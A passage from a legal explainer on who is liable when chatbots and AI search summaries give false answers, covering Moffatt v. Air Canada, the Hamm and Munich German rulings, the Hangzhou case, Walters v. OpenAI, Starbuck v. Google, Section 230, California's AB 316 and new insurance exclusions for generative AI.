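The Hangzhou result makes sense because the offer was so far from anything the developer was selling. The furniture shop's chatbot is a harder case. The shop installed it to tell customers the returns terms, and may even allow it to approve refunds, so a customer could argue that the shop was using the chatbot to convey the shop's intentions. The shop would reply that it had authorised the chatbot to state the 30-day limit, not to invent another. None of the three rulings settles this. Marian Klingebiel, a lawyer whose commentary on the Hamm judgment appears in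 Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), warns that false statements about products, prices or delivery may create contractual obligations as well as claims for damages.

A customer may not need a contract to recover money. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, did not name a legal claim, but the tribunal recognised the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. It has five elements, and the tribunal found all of them:

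1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service and Moffatt was a consumer buying it.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot and the airline's own web page gave contradictory rules.
3. It made the statement negligently, since it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

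The tribunal gave the least explanation for its finding of negligence. It discussed no testing or monitoring by Air Canada and did not set out what reasonable care for a chatbot would involve. An operator with good records might do better on this point. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among legal scholars that includes a message from Low (2024), Steve Hedley described the ruling as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Business Law Today also cautions that the ruling did not come from a court.

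### Whether the customer could rely on it

The chatbot gave Moffatt a link to the correct rule. Air Canada argued that this was enough, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust the page titled "Bereavement travel" more than the chatbot, or should have to check one part of a company's website against another. A link to the right policy may help customers, but an operator cannot count on it as a defence if the chatbot's answer contradicts that policy.

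In Hamm, the association only had to show that the false titles were likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. German law did not require proof that any patient had relied on the chatbot. Aesthetify replied that people know chatbots make mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles, which were correct. The judges found no evidence that people are generally this cautious. They believed that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer errors. They also doubted that Aesthetify would have installed a chatbot that it expected customers to distrust.

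The Hangzhou court took nearly the opposite view. It held that the user could not reasonably treat the compensation offer as a serious commitment, because generative AI is probabilistic and its output is uncertain. The rulings differ partly because of what the chatbots had stated. A doctor's qualification and a refund deadline are ordinary facts that a company knows about itself and that customers often ask about. A chatbot's offer to pay a large sum if it is wrong should make most people suspicious.

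The sofa promise is closer to the refund deadline, because sixty days is a plausible returns limit and the customer asked the business that sets it. The shop's position would be stronger if the chatbot had promised something implausible, such as a free house, or if the customer had already read the 30-day limit on the receipt. A customer who uses the model for professional work may also have to check its answers more carefully, just as courts expect lawyers to check their citations and sanction those who file invented ones.

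### What the false answer cost

Moffatt's loss was the difference between the full price and the bereavement fare. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way. The airline was in the best position to prove a different figure but produced none, so the tribunal accepted $380. It added the taxes and airport charges that Moffatt would have paid anyway, and set damages at $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the award came to CA$812.02.

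The damages should have been slightly higher, at $670.88. The tribunal totalled the two full-price tickets at $1,630.36, but the prices it lists add up to $1,640.36. It also overstated the cost of one reduced ticket by $10. Air Canada wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but the airline had no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

These are small amounts for an airline, but a chatbot that gives the same false answer to thousands of customers could produce thousands of such claims. In the German case, the court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three claims about its directors and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. Aesthetify also had to pay the costs of the case and €260 for the association's warning letter. The association did not have to prove that anyone had lost money.

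In Hangzhou, the user's failure to prove harm counted against them. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news outlet, reports that a user in such a case must show both that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. A wrong campus address could cause such harm if it led an applicant to miss an interview.

A company can also lose customers over a false answer, even if nobody sues. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the company Anysphere, found that the program logged them out when they switched devices. One of them wrote to customer support, and a chatbot named "Sam" replied by email with a policy that did not exist, saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek reports.

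The user posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News. Other users then reported cancelling their subscriptions, and some complained that Cursor had not told them Sam was a machine (Goldman, *A customer support AI went rogue*, 2025). Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and said the company had no such rule. He later explained that a change meant to make login sessions more secure had caused the problem for some users (Fanatical Futurist, *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy*, 2025). Cursor refunded the user and began labelling AI-written support emails.

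The company did not publish the number of cancellations, so the cost is unknown. The false answer probably did more harm than the bug itself, because it presented a temporary fault as a permanent policy. Customers may wait for a company to repair a bug, but those who need two devices have good reason to leave if they are told that using two is against policy.

### Warnings, safeguards and corrections

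Warnings helped the developer in Hangzhou, which had placed notices about possible errors on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently in the chat interface. The court treated these as part of a wider duty of care. Developers had to control illegal content strictly, tell users about the limits of the service, and use industry-standard technical measures to improve accuracy, but they did not have to guarantee that every answer was true. The developer had completed the required government filing and security assessment and showed that it had several layers of safeguards. The court would expect more from services in areas such as healthcare or psychological counselling.

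A company that wants to rely on its precautions needs to prove that it took them. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, recommends keeping incident logs and dated versions of the warnings and terms that users saw. Liang also lists retrieval-augmented generation among the safeguards that can support a defence in China.

It is less clear whether a warning would have protected the airline or the clinic. Aesthetify relied on the public's general awareness of AI errors, not on a notice next to its chatbot, so the Hamm court did not have to decide how much a prominent notice would help. The court's comments on customers' trust in machines are a bad sign for operators. Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff, which sets out its conditions for passengers, but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. The tribunal therefore never decided whether such terms could protect the airline.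 In the scholars' discussion, Low asked what the terms were and whether they would survive a consumer's challenge.

A general notice that "answers may be wrong" is also a poor fit for a shop that wants customers to use its chatbot, because a customer who has to check everything, including the returns limit, has little reason to use it. A notice that the customer is talking to an AI serves a different purpose. Klingebiel notes that the EU's AI Act requires such disclosure from 2 August 2026. It would have answered the complaint about Sam's identity, but the invented device limit would still have been false.

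The German case went to court even though Aesthetify had corrected the error. The company switched off its chatbot immediately after the warning letter of 10 April 2025, and by 23 April it had made the changes and admitted the mistake, which it called a regrettable technical oversight. But it would not sign the undertaking that the association demanded, a formal promise to pay a penalty if the false claims appeared again. German law presumes that a company that has broken the rules once may do so again, and normally only such an undertaking removes the presumption. The association sent a second letter and sued when the deadline passed.

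Signing would also have been risky, because a company that runs a language model cannot be certain that a reworded question won't bring back the false claim, and each recurrence could trigger the penalty. A keyword filter reduces that risk, but it may also block true answers, such as one about a doctor at the clinic who really is a specialist. A German operator that receives such a letter should take legal advice before the deadline, as Härting recommends, and should not assume that a technical repair will settle the matter. It should still make the repair at once, even though doing so may help to prove that it controls the chatbot, because leaving the false answer in place would mislead more customers.

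### Why the results differ

The claimants in the three cases wanted different things and had to prove different things.

| | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Hamm | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the false answer | The airline's own refund rule | The clinic's own directors | A university unconnected with the developer |
| Legal claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Misleading commercial act | Binding promise, and fault-based liability for false information |
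| Proof of fault needed? | Yes | No | Yes, for the false information |
| Proof of loss needed? | Yes | No | Yes, for the false information |
| Result | CA$812.02 | Order to stop, and €260 | Claim dismissed |

The German association had the easiest task because it sought an order to stop a misleading statement. Such an order protects future customers, so it does not matter whether the company was careless or whether anyone has lost money yet. Fault and loss could have mattered if a patient had sued Aesthetify for compensation. The Hangzhou user was asking for money and had to show why the developer should pay.

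The user might have had an easier case if the court had classified the chatbot as a product, because under China's product quality law a producer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. The court held that generative AI is a service because it has no stable quality standard that anyone could inspect. It also worried that strict liability would burden developers and slow innovation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, counts software as a product.

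Much of the remaining difference between the rulings comes from who the defendant was. A general-purpose chatbot receives unpredictable questions about every subject, and the Hangzhou court thought it technically unfeasible for the developer to check every answer. Air Canada and Aesthetify were answering questions about themselves, so they had the correct information and could predict what customers would ask. If the Hangzhou developer had answered a question about its own subscription prices, the court's reasoning would have helped it much less. General-purpose services can also lose, and a Munich court has ruled against Google over false statements about others.

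These differences do not explain all of the disagreement. The Hamm judges thought that consumers trust machines. The Hangzhou judges thought that users should know better than to rely on a chatbot's promise, which is partly a judgment about how people ought to behave rather than a claim about how they do. Neither court appears to have relied on a study of what users believe. Courts could move in either direction as warnings become more familiar or chatbots more accurate.

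For the furniture shop, the Canadian and German decisions are the closer comparison. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that they may be part of a trend towards holding companies strictly liable, in effect, for what chatbots on their own websites tell customers. The evidence for a trend is still thin, because the Canadian decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and the German one is not final. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's June 2026 case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The Federal Court of Justice appears not to have ruled yet.

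DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. In October, Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* compared four recent hallucination cases from China, Germany and the United States and concluded that courts increasingly expect AI providers to manage the risk. Courts appear to have issued no new rulings about a company's customer chatbot since September.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

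California has dealt with part of Aesthetify's argument by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section covers both the company that trains a model and the shop that puts it on a website.

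Under AB 316, the claimant still has to establish a legal claim, such as negligence or misrepresentation, and the defendant keeps its other defences. If the sofa customer sued in California, the shop could not defend itself by saying that the model had invented the 60-day limit on its own. It could still dispute causation by arguing that the customer never read the chatbot's reply and would have kept the sofa until day 45 anyway. It could also raise comparative fault, meaning how much each party contributed to the harm, with evidence that the vendor had loaded another shop's returns page.

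The law also allows evidence about foreseeability, which may cause disputes. A shop might claim that it could not have foreseen the model's answer. This is close to claiming that the model acted on its own, but it concerns the shop's own knowledge and precautions. The shop's claim would be weak for an answer about a returns limit, because customers constantly ask about returns and chatbots are known to invent policies. It would be stronger for a strange answer that appeared only after a user spent an hour trying to provoke it.

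The main effect may be to keep the dispute focused on what people did. Baker Botts, a US law firm, says the principle moves accountability to those who built, modified or deployed the system. The section does not specify how a court should divide responsibility among them.

### Passing the cost to a vendor or an insurer

A shop that has compensated its customer may want to recover the money from the company that supplied the chatbot. The Hamm ruling illustrates why it usually has to do this separately. A contractor had developed and configured Aesthetify's chatbot, but this gave Aesthetify no defence against the consumer association. DLA Piper likewise warns that companies may not be able to avoid responsibility to consumers by blaming a developer or vendor.

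The contract between the shop and the vendor then affects how much of the loss each bears. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover certain losses of the other, and a liability cap limits how much that party must pay. Suppose the chatbot gives the same false answer to 100 customers and the shop pays each of them $400. If the vendor has agreed to indemnify the shop but the contract caps its liability at a year's fees of $10,000, the shop bears $30,000 of the $40,000 even if the vendor was entirely to blame.

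Before signing, a shop that plans to run a chatbot should check whether the vendor's indemnity covers false answers, since a vendor may cover copyright claims but exclude inaccurate output. It should also check who must keep the logs, because without them it may be unable to show whether an error came from the vendor's settings or its own outdated returns page. If the vendor licenses its model from a separate developer, it may have accepted a low cap on the developer's liability and be unwilling to offer the shop a higher one.

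Insurance is another way to share the loss, but many policies are changing. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, a common business policy that covers bodily injury and property damage under "Coverage A" and harms such as libel under "Coverage B".

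Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the broadest form, CG 40 47, which removes both kinds of cover for harm arising out of generative AI. Two narrower forms from the Insurance Services Office are both titled *Exclusion* (2025). CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B, while CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that is "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", which easily includes a customer chatbot.

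These exclusions would probably have made no difference in a case like Moffatt's, because general liability insurance was already unlikely to cover that kind of loss. A customer who pays too much for a ticket has suffered neither bodily injury nor property damage, and a false refund rule is not libel. The exclusions matter more if a chatbot's dangerous assembly instructions cause a wardrobe to fall on someone, or if a chatbot falsely accuses a competitor of fraud.

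Purely financial losses more often fall under errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. The law firm Fenwick explains that technology companies' policies could cover liability for software errors without mentioning AI, but that insurers increasingly want to define or exclude the risk. Independent Agent reports that the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone, not just the policyholder. In an errors-and-omissions policy, this wording could exclude a chatbot's false refund promise even if the chatbot belonged to a vendor.

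Some insurers sell the missing cover separately. Independent Agent describes a planned policy from Testudo, a specialist in this market, that would cover a third party's financial loss from misstatements in AI output. It is meant for companies that use a vendor's system, for example as a customer service chatbot, not for those that develop or customise models. The policy is "claims-made", which generally means it covers claims that arrive while it is in force. A shop that cancels the policy in March may not be covered if a customer makes a claim in April about an answer from February.

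Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells the alternative and so has an interest in that forecast. By mid-2026 the figure was still unknown. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's note, reports that CG 40 47 was beginning to appear on policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that it might not become clear how widely the exclusions were used until companies renewed their policies. Rather than wait, an operator can ask its insurer now, in writing, whether the policy would pay if the chatbot promised customers a refund that the company does not offer.

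## Assessing liability for false statements about people and companies

A false answer can also harm someone who has never used the chatbot. Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's chatbot how its sofas compare with a rival's, and the chatbot falsely replies that a regulator fined the rival last year for using flammable foam. The rival may lose sales and could sue the shop. In the United States its main claim would be defamation, which means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. German law protects a company's reputation differently. Courts in both countries have ruled on AI-written statements of this kind, and they differ on how far a user's ability to doubt or check an answer protects the company that supplied it.

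### What a claimant has to prove

The rules vary between US states, but a claimant generally has to prove a false statement of fact, publication, fault and harm.

The statement must be false, and readers must be able to take it as fact. "The rival uses flammable foam" qualifies if it is false, while "the rival's sofas are ugly" is an opinion. When software wrote the sentence, the two sides are likely to argue about how seriously people take such software, with the claimant citing the confident wording and the company citing its warnings about errors.

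Publication means that the statement reached at least one person other than the claimant. A private chat with a single customer is enough. If the rival's owner typed the question and nobody else saw the answer, there was no publication. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a screenshot of the owner's chat does not prove that any customer received the same sentence. The best evidence is usually in the operator's logs.

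Fault is harder to apply to software. A private claimant usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to show "actual malice", the legal term for knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Nobody at the shop had seen the sentence about foam before the chatbot produced it, so the rival would have to examine what people did earlier, such as how they tested the chatbot and handled complaints. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams noted that a public figure must ultimately prove actual malice in the particular people responsible for the publication, not just in the company as a whole.

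Harm can be lost business, a damaged reputation or distress. Lost business is hard to prove because customers rarely explain why they bought elsewhere, and a company may never learn what a chatbot wrote about it in a private chat. Delaware lets claimants sue without proof of financial loss over certain grave statements, such as an accusation of a serious crime. This rule is called defamation per se, and Tennessee does not recognise it.

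### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe the answer

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington state. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the same document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after several more attempts it produced a summary anyway. This time it described the lawsuit as being about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, whom it named as Mark Walters.

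Walters is a radio host, and the real lawsuit did not accuse him of anything. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had the complaint and a press release, and found within an hour and a half that the summary was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment, ruling without a trial that the evidence could not support the claim.

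Cason gave three independent reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a cutoff date, which fell before the lawsuit began. OpenAI's terms also warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce what he called "flat-out fictional responses".

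Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent man would not release a system that invents false statements about people. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took, which negligence law does not do. Because Walters was a public figure on gun rights, he also had to prove actual malice, and he failed to do so.

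Finally, Walters admitted under pretrial questioning that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for any loss.

Cason counted the warnings in OpenAI's favour twice, as a reason for readers to doubt the output and as a sign of care. But the reader in this case was unusually well informed, with a court document to compare with the output, which a customer asking about a rival's sofas does not have. If a radio station had believed the summary and dropped Walters's programme, the first and third reasons would have been much weaker.

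In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks *Walters v OpenAI* was too weak a case to offer much guidance. He observes that if general disclaimers were enough to defeat a defamation claim, such lawsuits would be pointless. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, since a company of its size largely sets that practice and smaller ones may struggle to match it. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) adds that the decision drew on specifics of Georgia law and on US free speech principles, so courts elsewhere may decide differently.

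### Starbuck v. Google: repeated complaints

Robert Starbuck, a US filmmaker and activist, says he complained to Google for almost two years before suing. According to his complaint, he found in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him that day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google meanwhile merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Google's legal department received letters that Starbuck sent on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

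The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs from Google's AI tools between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault, several versions of a criminal record and four claims that Starbuck took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that the tools invented all of this, along with sources to support it. Google does not contend that any of the outputs were true.

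Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the facts alleged in the complaint as true and may dismiss the case only if the plaintiff could not win on any reasonable reading of them. Federal courts demand more, requiring that a claim be plausible rather than just possible.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs. The complaint mentioned his children and colleagues, and two unnamed people who approached him about things they learned from Google's AI. Adams held that this was enough for now. Google also relied on Walters, but this failed because Cason had decided that case after both sides had produced evidence, and because Delaware law, as Adams read it, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. If that reading holds, a sceptical reader like Riehl would not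 by himself defeat a claim in Delaware, although the court would still ask whether a reasonable reader could have taken the output as true.

Google's warnings did not help it at this stage either, because Adams had no evidence of how they were worded, how prominent they were or which users saw them, and declined to assume these facts. Starbuck's account of his distress and his fear of an attack on his family was enough to meet the harm requirement under the law of either Delaware or Tennessee, where he lives.

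Adams did not find that Google had defamed anyone. It remains open whether anyone apart from Starbuck received any of the 22 outputs, whether the warnings would have made a reasonable reader doubt them, and whether anyone responsible at Google knew they were false. Google accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not have to rule on that. Surviving a motion to dismiss is also weak evidence that a plaintiff will win. In January 2024 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let Walters's case continue, but OpenAI won it 16 months later.

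### How good is the figure of 2,843,917 users?

Starbuck alleges in his complaint that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's AI. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe this figure but disbelieve what the AI produced about him. Adams replied that the court did not yet know what the system could do, and that it was at least possible that the AI tracked its users, had counted correctly and had not been responding to manipulation by Starbuck. The judge then relied on the figure to infer that other people had received at least some of the outputs.

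The inference is defensible under such a low standard, but the figure is almost worthless as evidence of how many people saw anything. A language model has no record of its conversations with other users unless somebody gives it access to one. If a user asks for a number, the model can invent a plausible one, just as it can invent a birthday. It can write an exact seven-digit figure as easily as "about three million", so the precision doesn't show that the figure came from a database.

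The same doubt applies to another part of the complaint, in which Google's AI "admitted" that it was deliberately engineered to be biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. A model does not reliably learn its developers' motives from training, and a leading question can easily produce a confession.

A quick test is to ask the chatbot for the number in several new conversations. If the answer changed each time, the model was almost certainly making it up. A stable answer would prove little, because the figure might have come from news reports about the lawsuit. Google's logs would be far better evidence. Analysts could search them for outputs that mention Starbuck, remove duplicate users and read the results to see which contained one of the 22 claims. Starbuck can request these records in discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The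 true number might be large, but the chatbot's answer isn't evidence that it is.

### The Munich injunction against Google

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the usual links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher with unrelated companies, alleged that the publisher kept changing its name to avoid identification, and advised readers on what to do.

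None of the linked pages made that connection. The top source was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publisher. In RAG terminology, the answer was both false and ungrounded.

After the publisher and a subsidiary went to court, the Munich Regional Court I (2026, case 26 O 869/26) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

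Google defended itself as a search engine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that a search engine does not have to check the pages it links to, and must act only when someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges thought an AI Overview was different, for reasons that PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* groups under three headings:

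1. The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, where a search engine would only have listed links.
2. It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges gave this reason the most weight.
3. The publisher could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims. If Google was not responsible either, the publisher might have had no remedy.

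The statements were therefore Google's own, and Google could not use the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's content. The judges added that Google could check an overview by comparing it with its source pages. This check for groundedness would have caught the invented connection without anyone having to investigate the publisher.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. Many people read only the headline, so a newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside gives more context. The overview gave readers no reason to doubt it, and it would be little use if they had to check every link. The Hamm judges had made a similar point about the clinic's chatbot.

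It is still unsettled whether a prominent warning would affect liability. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that overviews now end with a note in small grey type saying that AI responses may include mistakes. It is unclear from the judgment whether the note was there in January, and TCI Law doubts that a note so easy to miss would be enough.

German law was also more favourable to the publisher on proof. Because the factual claims were damaging, Google had to prove that they were true. It pointed to customer reviews, but these complained about poor service, not about people being tricked into subscriptions. The phrase "known for dubious business practices" counted as an opinion, which German law usually protects, but it lost that protection because it rested on the invented connection. Google won on the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency,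 because the judges did not think this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publisher had not shown that it was false.

In both the Munich case and Walters, a model attached alleged misconduct to the wrong name. The results differ partly because the publisher, like the consumer association in Hamm, sought an order to stop, which is easier to obtain than the damages Walters wanted. The readers also differed. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and knew its faults, whereas someone who uses an ordinary search engine, as TCI Law points out, has not asked for an AI answer and may be less alert to its errors.

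The official text of the Munich ruling is dated 28 May 2026, as is the ruling in Vetrugno (2026), *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, but news reports disagree about the date. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported on Friday 12 June that the court had ruled that day, but that was when the case reached the international press.

It is unclear whether Google has appealed. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who said that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that the company planned to appeal. The Decoder's headline, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, suggests that Google has already done so, but the article describes only a plan. Google had one month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, and there seem to be no reports that it filed or that the court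 ruled on an appeal. Even without an appeal, the injunction is provisional, so a full trial could still reach a different result.

### Other German rulings

Before the Munich ruling, the Hamburg Regional Court had also attributed an AI's statement to the company that ran it. In September 2025 it issued an injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. Grok made the statement from its own account on X, where it replies to users in public. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own because it appeared on that account. Publication is also easier to prove there than in a private chat, because anyone on X can read the reply.

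According to the German law firm SKW Schwarz, the recent decisions treat a provider as liable in principle for an AI output, as if it had written the text itself, when people would understand the output as the provider's own statement. The statement must still be false. In a Frankfurt case from September 2025, described by PPC Land, the court accepted that a wrong AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the overview was not false.

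### Does Section 230 protect a language model's answers?

In the United States, a company in Google's position might defend itself under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a review on the furniture shop's website that falsely accuses a rival of using flammable foam, the rival can sue the customer but generally not the shop. It is disputed whether the shop has the same protection when its chatbot makes the accusation.

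Those who argue that Section 230 does not protect generative AI output point to the law's definition of a content provider, which covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. No user or website had written that Walters embezzled money, so it is hard to name anyone other than OpenAI who provided that statement. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though his remark was not a ruling.

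The opposing argument is that a model, like a search engine, only processes what other people wrote, and search engines have long had legal protection for doing this. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases, so a man's name appeared next to a charge of indecency with a child that had nothing to do with him. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because other people had written the text and Google had only shortened it automatically. An AI summary that mixes up two companies could be seen as a more elaborate version of the same mistake.

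The defence should be strongest when the accusation really comes from someone else. If the shop's chatbot finds the false review and accurately reports that a customer made the claim, the shop does little more than display the review. If the chatbot drops the words "a customer claims" and presents the accusation as fact, the shop has added an assertion of its own. If no document mentions foam, the argument that the model only summarised is very weak. The 22 outputs in Starbuck's case would fall into this last group if, as he alleges, even their sources were invented.

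Neither American case has tested the Section 230 defence. Cason did not rely on it, and Google did not include it in its three arguments for dismissal in Delaware, though it may still raise it. California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, could not take away a federal protection. Until an appeals court decides whether Section 230 covers sentences that a chatbot composes, an operator would be unwise to count on it.

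### What changes once someone complains

An operator that has received no complaint about a false statement can argue that it knew its chatbot made mistakes but not that it would make this one. The argument worked for OpenAI. In a passage quoted by the think tank AEI, Cason found "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that Riehl's output would probably be false. Walters had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages.

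If the rival writes to the shop on Monday about the invented fine and the chatbot repeats it on Friday, the shop can no longer argue that it had no way of knowing. Adams noted that courts have treated a refusal to retract a false statement as possible evidence of actual malice. Starbuck's two letters are therefore important, since all 22 outputs came after them. But neither side had given the judge copies, so their exact contents are unknown. Adams held only that the letters might have described the same false claims and reached the people who could act on them.

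The law is unsettled on how specific a complaint has to be. Google could argue that a letter about an invented assault gave it no warning of an invented shooting. Starbuck could reply that Google knew by then that its AI tended to invent crimes about him. Starbuck's position seems more reasonable for falsehoods of the same general kind, because a model can keep producing new variations, and a company that had to respond only to exact repetitions could treat each one as the first.

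Google also argued that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for what the AI produced. At trial, though, Starbuck will have to prove what particular people knew.

In Munich, the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews no longer contained the contested claims, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. These changes did not prevent the injunction, because Google had not given a formal undertaking and the judges still saw a risk that the claims would return.

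The judges considered whether Google's duty to check should begin only when someone complains, but they did not need to decide because the publisher had complained by two routes. They rejected the idea that Google had to act only on obvious violations, since Google could itself compare the overview with its sources.

Operators should take complaints seriously wherever they arrive. A web form helps sort them, but a lawyer's letter still counts as notice if it goes to the wrong inbox. Whoever receives a complaint should record the date, save the disputed answer and pass both to someone who can change the chatbot. Tracing the cause may take time, so it makes sense to block answers on the subject in the meantime.

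The operator should also check whether the complaint is accurate, because a rival that did pay a fine may still want the chatbot to stop mentioning it. A furniture shop loses little by keeping its chatbot from discussing competitors, but a general search service would lose much more. TCI Law gives the example of someone who asks whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt. An AI that avoided every negative statement about a company could not help them.

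### Wolf River Electric and proof of lost business

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may be able to prove the harm that Walters could not. Its sales staff noticed a run of cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had cancelled after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued Wolf River. The company sued Google on 11 March 2025.

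A customer who testifies that they cancelled a contract because of an AI-written claim could help prove publication, belief and financial loss. Wolf River would still have to prove fault. If the court does not regard it as a public figure, negligence would probably be enough, and Wolf River would not have to show what anyone at Google knew.

The case has so far been held up by a dispute over which court should hear it. Google moved it from state to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked to have it sent back. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, an undated overview by a US law firm, describes that request as pending. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Google is liable. Other disputes end without any ruling. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta over false statements by its AI was settled within four months.

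### Complaints about accuracy under data-protection law

People in the EU can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies whether or not their reputation was damaged. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Such an error is unlikely to be defamatory, but it is still inaccurate personal data. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person.

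In 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, on behalf of a Norwegian man who ChatGPT said had murdered two of his children. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number of children, which would make it more convincing to anyone who knew him. The regulation protects living individuals, not companies, so it would not have helped the Munich publisher or the furniture shop's rival.

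## Measuring false answers and deciding when the chatbot should decline

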